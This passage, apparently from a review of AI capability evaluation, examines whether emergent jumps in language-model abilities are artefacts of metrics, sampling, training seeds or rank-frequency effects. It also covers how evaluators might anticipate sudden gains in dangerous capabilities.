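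"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look like a jump. It used the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answers were scored by accuracy, performance seemed to jump with model size on answers of four or five digits. When the same answers were scored by edit distance, performance improved gradually, so the difference between the two curves came entirely from the scoring.

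Schaeffer and colleagues then went back to accuracy and generated more test questions. The smallest models had low but above-chance accuracy, where a smaller test had suggested none, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. For anyone who thinks only correct answers should count, this is the stronger of the two results because it doesn't change the definition of success. Still, four models are very few, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so the tests would have missed an abrupt change between those two sizes.

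For models they could not query, they analysed published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. The jumps in a list compiled by Wei appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Two of these, exact match with the right answer and the multiple-choice score described above, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps. That share is weaker evidence than it looks, because a metric used for more tasks will have more reported jumps whatever causes them. With so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some jumps could also have arisen by chance.

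Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct check using Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs on BIG-Bench were public. On tasks where the multiple-choice score jumped, they replaced it with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so a lower score is better. The jumps disappeared when they measured performance this way.

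*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found a weakness in this check. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75. A model that puts 70% on an option picked at random and 10% on each of the others averages 1.02. Both models are guessing, so an improvement from 1.02 to 0.75 shows only that the model has stopped being overconfident. In the paper's own models, the Brier score improved for some time while performance on two sets of exam questions was no better than guessing. The probability of the correct option, which is also a continuous measure, did not rise above chance until later. LaMDA's gradual improvement may have been different, but a smooth curve in the Brier score is not enough on its own to show that a model is getting better at picking the correct answer.

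Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image models that had not been known for them. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images all at once. They got the same effect with other networks by giving credit only when several handwritten characters in a row were classified correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how many of the published jumps arose that way. The researchers say that language models may have emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages.

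More recent reviews agree with that narrower claim. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases. As evidence that it does not explain them all, they cite sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during single training runs.

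### Sampling until a success

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, accepted the argument about sampling but rejected the change of metric. They argued that a smoother score does not explain a sudden rise in the score that people care about. They kept the ordinary definition of success and measured it more finely.

Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r of them are correct, then estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. To save computing, they set r to 1 or 2 and capped attempts at 10,000 for programming problems and 100,000 for other tasks. PassUntil takes few samples on easy questions and many on hard ones, whereas a fixed test takes the same number on every question.

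With so few successes, the estimate is too high on average. If the true rate is one in 1,000 and r = 1, the average value of r/K is about seven in 1,000, because an occasional early success raises the average so much. With r = 2, the average is about twice the true rate. The alternative (r − 1)/(K − 1) is unbiased but requires at least two successes. Low rates from PassUntil are therefore better evidence of a trend across models than of the exact rate for any one model.

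Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and detected success rates on the order of one in 100,000 in the smaller ones. On one problem from HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems used to test Codex, the three smallest models had no recorded successes. The next three, with 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5 billion parameters, succeeded in 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of attempts. With only 100 attempts per model, the chances of seeing at least one success would have been 6%, 17% and 56%. On an easier problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. An average over both problems would mostly reflect the easier one, so the researchers also fitted a separate curve to each problem.

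At very low success rates, accidental correct answers can distort the results. One task was to identify a film from an emoji description, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the title. Some titles were common words such as "it", which small and large models produced by accident about equally often, so Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the 50 films. The method also cannot handle multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options gives a success rate of 25% and hides any small improvement.

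To forecast larger models, they used the formula

success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

where a higher c means a harder task and a higher α means faster improvement with size. If the formula is right, a graph of log(−log(success rate)) against log N is a straight line, which a forecaster can extend. All-or-nothing scoring does not bend the line. When L equally hard steps must all succeed, −log(success rate) is multiplied by L, and the whole line simply moves up by log L.

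Hu and colleagues used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that the 2.4-billion-parameter model would have a success rate of 5.987% on HumanEval. The actual rate was 5.990%, a relative error of 0.05%. This was the best of four such forecasts. The other three were off by about 2%, 3% and 19%, which is still respectable given that some of the success rates were below 1%. But the target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model used for the forecast, and many jumps in the literature occur across much wider gaps in model size.

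On five of eight artificial tasks, such as copying an unusual date format from a few examples, success improved faster and faster relative to the straight line as models grew. Hu and colleagues call this *accelerated emergence*. Multi-step scoring cannot explain it if each step follows the formula. They proved that when steps improve at different speeds, the combined line bends the other way, because the slowest step increasingly limits the result. They suggested instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for a task, and that the best one determines its success. A curve for two mechanisms fitted the results better, but it also had more adjustable values, and each task had only 20 questions. Hu and colleagues call their own check of the idea superficial.

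### Which score matters

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reported a dispute over the choice of metric. Koyejo favoured partial credit, because 376 is much closer to the sum of 100 and 278 than −9.34 is, yet both are equally wrong when scored by accuracy. Wei replied that the earlier reports were sound because only the right answer matters in arithmetic.

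Wei is right that a nearly correct answer can have little practical use. Someone who needs the exact sum cannot do much with 376, and code that almost compiles does not run. For dangerous capabilities, too, the rate of complete success is the best measure of what a model can do unaided. If that rate goes from 0.1% to 35% between two releases, the danger has grown sharply, even if the success rate per step rose smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds, following Du and colleagues, that even a continuous score can show a practically important jump if performance passes a relevant baseline, such as chance.

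The best measure of present danger may not be the best way to predict future danger. In the ten-step example, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the whole task less than 3% of the time. An evaluator who had scored each step would have seen step accuracy rise from 50% to 60% to 70%, and would have had reason to expect a large rise in whole-task accuracy soon. Partial credit also helps assess present danger when a person could correct the model's mistakes. An expert may be able to repair an attack plan with one faulty step, which would make the plan dangerous even if a novice could do no harm with it.

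Partial credit gives a useful warning only if the steps improve together. Suppose a model gets each of nine steps right 99% of the time and a tenth step right once in 1,000 attempts. On average it completes 8.9 steps, but its accuracy on the whole task is 0.09%. If a new model raises the success rate on the difficult step to 50%, the average rises only to 9.4 steps, while accuracy on the whole task jumps to 46%. The average score would have given no useful warning of this jump, but a separate record of the difficult step might have, if the evaluator had run enough trials to measure a success rate of one in 1,000 and the rate had risen gradually through earlier models.

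### Explaining a jump and predicting it

A researcher who finds a smooth measure after seeing a jump has shown that the jump could be an artefact of scoring or sampling. But to predict the jump, the researcher would have had to choose the measure in advance, observe it in smaller models, and use it to estimate the larger model's score. In Quanta Magazine, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues did not explain how to tell which metrics would improve abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities were still unpredictable.

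An abrupt change can also be predictable. Water freezes abruptly, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when. A real jump in a model's success rate might be equally predictable if researchers knew what caused it. Predictability matters more than smoothness for safety planning, because a developer can prepare for an abrupt change it expects but can be surprised by a gradual one that nobody measured.

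Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) later studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They first measured the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they considered only the listed options and calculated the share of probability that went to the correct one, the correlation stayed that high for only about 40% of the questions. Converting the shares into right or wrong answers weakened the relationship again.

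The listed wrong options weaken the relationship between compute and score on multiple-choice tests. Suppose that a larger model doubles the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 2%, but triples the probability of the only listed alternative from 1% to 3%. The correct answer's share of the probability on the listed options falls from 50% to 40%, and the model now gets the question wrong. The Brier score uses the same shares, so it did not restore the relationship with compute. This limits the 2023 argument considerably, because a continuous metric may remove the visible jump and still be of little help in predicting the next model's score.

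How often prediction works depends heavily on the task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked published results on 46 tasks to see whether performance followed a simple curve as the models' loss fell. It did for 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance was noisy, got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, or rose sharply in a way that would have been hard to extrapolate from the early part of the curve. The 39% is the share of tasks where a curve fitted results that were already known, not the success rate of forecasts made beforehand.

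Lourie and colleagues also found that the pattern for one task could change between studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of loss, but a trend appeared in another study with a wider range. A forecaster with only the first BoolQ results might have concluded that larger models would not improve.

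*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that choosing metrics carefully can reduce irregular scaling but not eliminate it. Similarly, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that extrapolating performance on tasks remains difficult even with well-constructed metrics. Some optimism comes from work on proxy tasks, which are simpler tests whose results in small models track later performance on harder ones. According to Berti and colleagues, this work has found that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

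Measurements inside a model might give earlier warning than any score on its outputs, but Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, decide what to measure, and then trace it back through saved copies of the model. In a fair trial, they would fix the measure and publish the forecast before the ability appeared. They would also test several training runs, since runs that differ only in their random starting values can produce an ability at different times.

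## Jumps that remain after better measurement

The random starting values of a training run can determine whether and when a model gains an ability. This counts against the view that every reported jump is an artefact of measurement, which implies that jumps would disappear with enough trials and a continuous score. Schaeffer and colleagues, who made the best-known case that jumps are artefacts, acknowledged in their 2024 paper that emergence remains on many tasks despite continuous metrics.

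### Hundreds of training runs at each size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models from scratch at each size. Models of the same size differed only in their *seed*, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting values and the order of the training examples. In one experiment, the researchers trained 200 models per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then scored each on 64,000 sums of 40-digit numbers.

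At the smallest model sizes, no run could do the longer sums. At many larger sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low, and more of them landed in the high cluster as the models grew. The most common result therefore jumped at one size, while the average accuracy and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose more gradually. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually get results close to the most common ones and so see the jump.

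In a second experiment, the models had to count for twice as long as they had in training. One seed number gave a nearly straight line across model sizes, and another gave a sudden breakthrough, with the same training data and settings. (Using one seed number at two sizes does not make the two runs alike, so each curve is really a set of independent draws.)

The addition experiment used 64,000 sums per run, so a small sample cannot explain its clusters. To check whether all-or-nothing scoring could explain them, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. An average over all tokens would have hidden a single wrong digit, which is enough to make an answer wrong. The two clusters remained, so the models did differ in what they had learned.

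Successful runs at addition did appear abruptly as model size increased, when the models reached three layers, or a width of two attention heads (the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use). In the counting experiment, single-layer models were almost perfect at the lengths they were trained on, but none succeeded at longer lengths, however wide it was. This looks like a true minimum size. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a curve based on one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

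Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, an open model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times, then trained each copy further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. Above 20%, all copies scored around that level or higher. The clusters also appeared in the models' loss on MMLU, although the distribution of their ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak.

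This experiment is weaker evidence than the arithmetic. The copies in the low cluster had failed to learn the answer format, so the results mostly reflect luck in learning a format. Resetting part of a model is also not the same as training it from scratch.

A third experiment, on English grammar, gives cleaner evidence. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both a correct rule (move the main auxiliary verb) and a wrong one (move the first auxiliary verb). On sentences where the rules give different answers, models with three layers scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

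### One run per size is a sample of one

Suppose a training run has a 10%, 30%, 60% or 90% chance of learning a skill at four successive model sizes. If a researcher trains one model at each size, there is a 71% chance of a clean switch, in which every model up to some size lacks the skill and every larger one has it. If the researcher repeated the experiment, the switch could easily appear at a different size. There is also a 25% chance that some model lacks the skill when a smaller one has it.

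The upper bound for a null result applies to training runs as well as to trials. The 95% upper bound on the chance that another run of the same size would succeed is 95% after one failed run and 26% after ten. Extra trials on the finished model do not lower this bound, since they all come from the same run. Finding no sign of a skill after training the largest model once is therefore weak evidence about what a second run of the same design would produce.

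How much training runs vary depends on what researchers measure. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released repeated training runs of the Pythia models and found that average accuracy on common benchmarks was similar across seeds. The only two outliers were 410-million-parameter runs in which the training loss had spiked.

Individual answers were less stable. On two sets of science questions, van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of runs with different seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, because the models are small. Even so, two runs can get the same total by answering different questions correctly, and evaluators of dangerous capabilities often care more about a few specific tasks than the total.

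### A possible cause inside the model

Baherwani and colleagues examined single skills in the same Pythia runs. They tested each skill with one prompt and counted it as emerged if the finished model's most likely next token was correct. They then searched the saved copies for the first that passed, and dated the skill's emergence to the midpoint between that copy and the one before.

The test is small, with only one prompt per skill. The largest models succeeded ten times out of ten on the repeated sequence of numbers, but even that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. When the researchers tried several sequences, they listed only seven of the largest models as continuing every one.

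All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump in the probability of the right token, because that probability is a continuous measure. But for most of training, the saved copies of the model are 1,000 steps apart, or about two billion tokens of text. The jump therefore happened within about 0.7% of the training run, and copies saved more often might show a steady climb.

The better evidence for a real change comes from an intervention. Each attention head assigns weights to earlier tokens that determine how much information it takes from each. Baherwani and colleagues recorded these weights in the first copy that had the skill and inserted them, one head at a time, into the copy just before it. They then inserted the weights for the 16 heads that had most raised the probability of the right answer together. This recovered most of the gain, with no other change to the older copy. In the number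 task, one important head attended to the previous token and another located the token to copy.

Such patterns are *sparse*, meaning only a few of the earlier tokens matter. Training gives little guidance until a head happens to attend to roughly the right tokens, which could explain a long period without progress. The researchers tested this idea on artificial tasks where they knew the right pattern. In one task, a model had to compute each output from 3 of 16 input bits, and its loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, one output at a time. When they pushed the attention weights towards the right inputs, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

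Larger models usually have more attention heads, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head is a separate chance to find the pattern. If each of H heads found it independently with probability q, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − (1 − q)^H, the same formula as for pass@k. That chance would rise gradually with model size, even though each run either finds the pattern or does not. The formula is only a rough approximation, because most of the skills needed several heads working together.

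The date of emergence also varied between prompts for the same task, so an average over many prompts would look smoother than the result for any one prompt. A smooth overall loss could likewise be the sum of many small jumps, as it is in models where skills are learned in order of frequency. Baherwani and colleagues studied only elementary skills in models below one billion parameters and leave open whether the explanation holds for harder skills.

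### Jumps in training by reward

Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, can produce even sharper jumps. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wrote programming puzzles in an invented language so that no model could have seen the solutions. Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed because there were no successes to reward. The researchers instead began by rewarding the share of checks that each program passed, then switched to rewarding complete solutions. After the switch, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

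A larger test would not have removed this jump. It might have shown that the skill was rare at the start rather than absent, since 128 failures on any one puzzle are consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%. Partial credit would have predicted the jump poorly. When Sun and colleagues rewarded only the share of checks passed, that share stopped improving after about 100 steps and the rate of complete solutions stayed below 0.01%.

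*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that a similar pattern occurs in a simplified setting with tasks of several lengths. After a model masters one length, it earns almost no reward on the next for a long time, and then improves rapidly. A simpler case shows why. Suppose a model chooses between two actions, only one of which earns a reward, and takes the right one with probability p. Plain gradient training raises p at a rate proportional to

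p²(1 − p)²

because the model rarely takes the right action and so rarely gets the chance to learn from it. If p starts at 0.1%, the model spends about 81% of the time it needs to reach 99% below a success rate of 1%. On an ordinary graph this looks like a plateau followed by a jump. An evaluator who ran several thousand trials on each saved copy would see p rise tenfold during the plateau.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of training many times in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. Their small models played a game in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool will work. The models had first learned from recorded games in which players rarely switched tools in time. In 138 of 210 reinforcement learning runs, the model learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle. In 53 runs it learned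 to switch for all nine, and in only 19 for some of them. The researchers calculated each model's probabilities exactly, so none of this split comes from sampling error in the test.

The odds that a run would learn to switch were predictable, although nobody could tell in advance which runs would. The training method compares a group of attempts at the same problem, and the model can learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switches and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used the model's probabilities before training to calculate the expected number of such groups in a run. With about 10 expected groups, a run had a 10% chance of learning to switch. The chance rose to 50% with 35 groups and 90% with 80. At one level of rarity, no run learned to switch within the normal budget. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs did, compared with a predicted 15.1.

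These numbers come from one artificial game and models of at most 85 million parameters, and the researchers expect the threshold of 35 to differ in other settings. If the principle still holds there, a developer could measure a very low success rate before reinforcement learning and use it to estimate the odds of a jump during training.

### How large and how common the jumps are

A real threshold can be followed by gradual improvement rather than a large jump. When Du and colleagues trained more than 30 language models, scores on four of their twelve tests, including MMLU and a set of school maths problems, were no better than guessing until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters followed the same curve, so the threshold depended on loss rather than model size. The 2.2 figure applies only to their mixture of training text.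 Lourie and colleagues found that changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training datasets seemed better.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, reviews the published reports of sudden gains. The company's safety plan depends on *approximate continuity*, the assumption that general abilities improve fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. The assumption allows very fast progress in calendar time and some jumps, provided that the jumps are not too large, too frequent or too general.

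The review found only a few cases in which a score went from chance to above 90% in one step. Two of these were GPT-3's score on MAWPS, a set of maths word problems, and GPT-4's score on Hindsight Neglect, which came from a contest to find tasks that larger models do worse on. In both cases, training compute increased by a factor of roughly ten or more. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points.

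Shah and colleagues also point out that many of these curves include only a few models. With five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, even a smooth improvement can look like a jump. They cite a later analysis that accurately predicted abilities described in the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. Scores on broad benchmarks are easier to predict, but forecasts for a model with ten times the compute could still be off by as much as 20 percentage points.

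This is good evidence that very large jumps are uncommon, but it does not give a rate, because the review does not count how many tasks and models researchers examined without finding one. The 90% threshold also fits only some dangers. Shah and colleagues chose it because the harms they worry about most require a model to carry out complex plans reliably. An attacker who can easily retry may need only a 10% success rate, and a jump from zero to 10% would not have counted as dramatic.

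Shah and colleagues caution that academic studies usually keep the prompts and tools fixed while the model grows, so they would miss a sudden gain from a better way of using an existing model. If someone outside the company discovered such a method, users could gain abilities that no safety test had covered.

### Gradual ability with sudden consequences

A model's effect on the world can change suddenly even if its ability changes gradually. Suppose a fraud takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. Each attempt at the fraud costs the criminal $100, and each successful fraud brings in $500. As in the calculation by Sinha and colleagues, assume that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the model never corrects a mistake.

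| Success rate per step | Success on all 20 steps | Attempts per success | Average profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 87 | −$94 |
| 85% | 3.9% | 26 | −$81 |
| 90% | 12% | 8.2 | −$39 |
| 92% | 19% | 5.3 | −$6 |
| 93% | 23% | 4.3 | +$17 |
| 95% | 36% | 2.8 | +$79 |
| 99% | 82% | 1.2 | +$309 |

When the success rate per step rises from 92% to 93%, the success rate on the whole task rises only from 19% to 23%, which no evaluator would call emergence. But the fraud now makes money, so a criminal who would not have bothered before has a reason to run it as often as possible. The number of victims could rise from almost none to thousands without a jump in any test score.

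The threshold depends on conditions outside the model. If cheaper computing reduced the cost of an attempt to $20, the fraud would be profitable at a success rate of 4%, or about 85% per step. The model could then become dangerous without any change to it. If failed attempts led to arrest, the required success rate would be much higher.

Error correction can move a model across the threshold quickly. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of the steps in a 20-step task, and a checking program then detects 90% of its failed steps and lets the model retry each of those once. The success rate per step rises to 94.4%, and the success rate on the whole task rises from 1.2% to 32%, although the model itself has not improved. This example is idealized, since some real steps cannot be repeated and a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first.

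A safety team that wants warning of this kind of change has to estimate the success rate at which someone would start using the model for harm, then track how close current models are to that rate. If the team waits for test scores to start rising sharply, it could notice the change too late.

### Tests that separate the explanations

When a score jumps, evaluators can learn a lot without training another model. They can run more trials on the earlier models and score the same outputs with a continuous measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends varying the prompts, removing worked examples, separating easy tasks from hard ones, and looking for measurements inside the model that change before the visible jump. Checking copies of the model from partway through training costs little if the developer saved them. Repeating the training with new seeds costs the most and is usually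 impractical for the largest models, so researchers have to rely on smaller ones.

| Test | If the jump shrinks or disappears | If the jump remains | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trials on the same models | Earlier models had the skill at a low rate | Success rates differ sharply between these models | An unlucky training run |
| A continuous score | All-or-nothing scoring hid gradual progress | Scoring alone does not explain the jump | A score can improve while the model is still guessing |
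| More seeds at each size | The chance of learning the skill rises gradually with size | The skill may need a minimum model size | Rare successes, since ten failed runs still allow a 26% chance |
| Intermediate checkpoints (saved copies) | The skill grew steadily during training | The model gained the skill quickly during training | Gradual change between two saved copies |
| New prompts and tools on the earlier models | Earlier models could already do the task | The newer model probably accounts for the change | Prompts and tools that nobody tried |

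## Rank-frequency distributions and how sample size shapes them

When evaluators watch for many skills at once, they usually see the common ones first. Rarer skills appear as the test grows, and each can look like a new ability. How quickly they appear depends on how uneven the skills' frequencies are. A *rank-frequency distribution* describes this unevenness by listing items from most to least common, with the frequency of each.

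Suppose an evaluator gives a model a varied set of prompts, collects 1,000 outputs, and labels each output with the one skill it displays. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Rank | Skill | Outputs | Rank × outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise a document | 430 | 430 |
| 2 | Write a short program | 221 | 442 |
| 3 | Translate a paragraph | 142 | 426 |
| 4 | Find a bug | 103 | 412 |
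| 5 | Solve an equation | 62 | 310 |
| 6 | Plan an experiment | 38 | 228 |
| 7 | Write a phishing email | 2 | 14 |
| 8 | Exploit a software flaw | 1 | 8 |
| 9 | Forge a certificate | 1 | 9 |

In a test like this, any trial can show any skill. How often a skill appears therefore depends on which prompts are chosen, as well as on the model's ability and propensity.

### Four common curves

Linguists noticed more than a century ago that a word's frequency falls roughly in proportion to its rank. *Zipf's law* generalises this to

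C / r^a

where r is the rank. The exponent a sets how fast frequency falls. If a = 1, the tenth item is a tenth as common as the first, and if a = 2, it is a hundredth as common. C is the frequency of the commonest item, and its value follows from the requirement that all the frequencies add up to 1. With a = 1, rank times frequency is constant, as it nearly is for the first four skills in the table. The list must then end somewhere, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, as Boytsov (2017) points out in *A Simple Derivation of the Heap's Law from the Generalized Zipf's Law*. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, Zipf's law is a straight line with slope −a.

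*A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) reports that real word counts tend to depart from that line at both ends. Three other formulas allow for a bend.

The *Zipf-Mandelbrot law* adds a constant q to the rank:

C / (r + q)^s

This flattens the curve for the most common items. With s = 1 and q = 9, the first item is only 1.1 times as common as the second, instead of twice. At ranks far beyond q, the curve is almost the same as Zipf's law with exponent s.

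Under a *lognormal* distribution, the logarithms of the frequencies follow a bell curve. The share of items with frequency x is proportional to

(1/x) exp[−(ln x − μ)² / (2σ²)]

The median frequency is e^μ, and σ measures the spread. If σ = 2, about two-thirds of items have frequencies within a factor of 7.4 of the median. In a list of R items, the frequency at rank r is roughly exp(μ + σz), where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability r/R. A plot of frequency against rank on logarithmic axes bends steadily downwards.

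A *power law with a cut-off* multiplies Zipf's law by an exponential:

C r^(−a) e^(−λr)

At ranks well below 1/λ, the exponential factor makes little difference. At rank 1/λ it reduces the frequency to 37% of the power-law value, and at five times that rank to less than 1%. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) applies the same formula to the frequencies themselves, so the exponential factor limits how common an item can be, whereas here it applies to ranks and makes rare items even rarer.

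### A thousand skills that never change

Suppose a model has exactly 1,000 skills, with frequencies in proportion to 1/rank. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000 is about 7.485, so the skill at rank r has frequency

p_r = 1 / (7.485 r)

The commonest skill appears in 13.4% of outputs and the rarest in one of 7,485. The chance of seeing a given skill at least once in n independent trials is its pass@n, 1 − (1 − p_r)^n. Adding this up over all 1,000 skills gives the expected number of distinct skills seen:

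D(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_r)^n]

| Trials | Distinct skills expected | New since the row above | Chance that the next trial shows a new skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | – | 80% |
| 100 | 63 | 54 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 334 | 271 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 908 | 574 | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 92 | almost 0 |

An evaluator who increases the test from 1,000 trials to 10,000 will see more than 500 skills for the first time, even though the model has not changed.

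Suppose that the ten skills ranked 901 to 910 are dangerous capabilities. The evaluator should expect to see 0.15 of them in 100 trials, 1.4 in 1,000 and 7.7 in 10,000. An evaluator who ran these tests in order on three successive models with identical skills, one test per model, might well see none, then one, then eight, with the whole increase due to the number of trials.

### Heaps' law and where it stops

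The same sum explains *Heaps' law*, which describes how the number of distinct items grows with the sample. Under Zipf's law, an item should have appeared about once when n × C / r^a = 1, that is, when its rank is (Cn)^(1/a). Most commoner items will have appeared by then and most rarer ones will not. The number of distinct items therefore grows roughly as

D(n) ≈ K n^β, with β = 1/a

where K is a constant. Boytsov derives the same exponent formally by replacing the sum with an integral, assuming independent draws from an endless list with a above 1. If a = 2, for example, a test has to be 100 times larger to show ten times as many skills.

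The derivation does not cover a = 1, which is close to the usual value for words. Lü, Zhang and Zhou (2010), in *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law*, show that the relation is then approximately

D ln D = n

for a list with no fixed end. This is not a power law, but it can pass for one over a limited range. It gives about 190 distinct items for 1,000 draws, 1,380 for 10,000 and 10,770 for 100,000. Someone who fitted Heaps' law would find an exponent of 0.86 between the smaller two samples and 0.89 between the larger two. In the example with exactly 1,000 skills, the exponent falls instead, from 0.85 between 10 and 100 trials to 0.72 and then 0.43 over the next two tenfold increases.

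A Heaps exponent is therefore hard to interpret without the range of sample sizes used to estimate it. Lü and colleagues compared their formula, which accounts for sample size, with the prediction 1/a on 35 data sets, including words in books, keywords in journals and cases of influenza. Their formula predicted the growth exponent better in 34 of them. Sample size may also help explain a mismatch that Dębowski (2025) reports in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*. Simple estimates from novel-length texts often give a ≈ 1 and β ≈ 0.8, but β = 1/a implies β ≈ 1.

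If the list is finite, the count of distinct items must eventually grow more slowly. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico, 2026) describes three phases. At first nearly every draw is new, so the count grows in proportion to the sample. Heaps' law holds in the middle phase, and the count levels off once the sample has covered the whole list. For words, the middle phase typically lasts a few orders of magnitude, according to *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024).

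In the 1,000-skill example, the rarest skill should appear once in 7,485 trials on average, but about 150 skills will still be missing after that many trials. After 50,000 trials, the expected number missing is only 0.15. To be likely to see every skill, an evaluator therefore needs several times as many trials as the inverse of the lowest frequency, which the evaluator does not know in advance. Allegri and colleagues found that most of their data sets never reached the final phase. The exceptions included financial and genetic data, where researchers already knew almost all of the items.

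### How a small sample distorts the curve

The curve an evaluator plots from a sample can differ a good deal from the true one. In the 1,000-skill example, the most common skill appears about 134 times in 1,000 trials, give or take 11, so its observed rank is fairly reliable. But the skills whose true ranks are 20th and 30th should appear only 6.7 and 4.5 times on average, and the 30th has roughly a one-in-five chance of appearing more often than the 20th.

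Among rarer skills, the ranking means almost nothing. Of the 334 distinct skills in such a test, about 209 appear exactly once. They share ranks 126 to 334, and Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2019) note in *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* that the order of tied items is arbitrary. On the graph they form a flat shelf at 0.1%, the lowest frequency that 1,000 trials can record. The skill whose true rank is 334 has a frequency of 0.04%, so the right-hand end of the shelf is 2.5 times too high. The curve then stops, although the 666 unseen skills together make up 21% of all outputs. (The number of items seen once is also the starting point for Good-Turing estimates of what remains unseen.)

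Pilgrim and Hills (2020), in *Bias in Zipf's Law Estimators*, show the same pattern with 200 draws from 60 items whose probabilities follow Zipf's law. The observed frequencies bunch above the true curve and then drop sharply. They explain that the usual fitting methods treat the nth most frequent item in the sample as the nth most probable. An item that happens to appear too often gets both a higher count and a better rank, so the errors in count and rank are linked. In simulations with 100,000 draws, a standard method overestimated the exponent whenever the true value was below about 1.5, as it is in most estimates for words.

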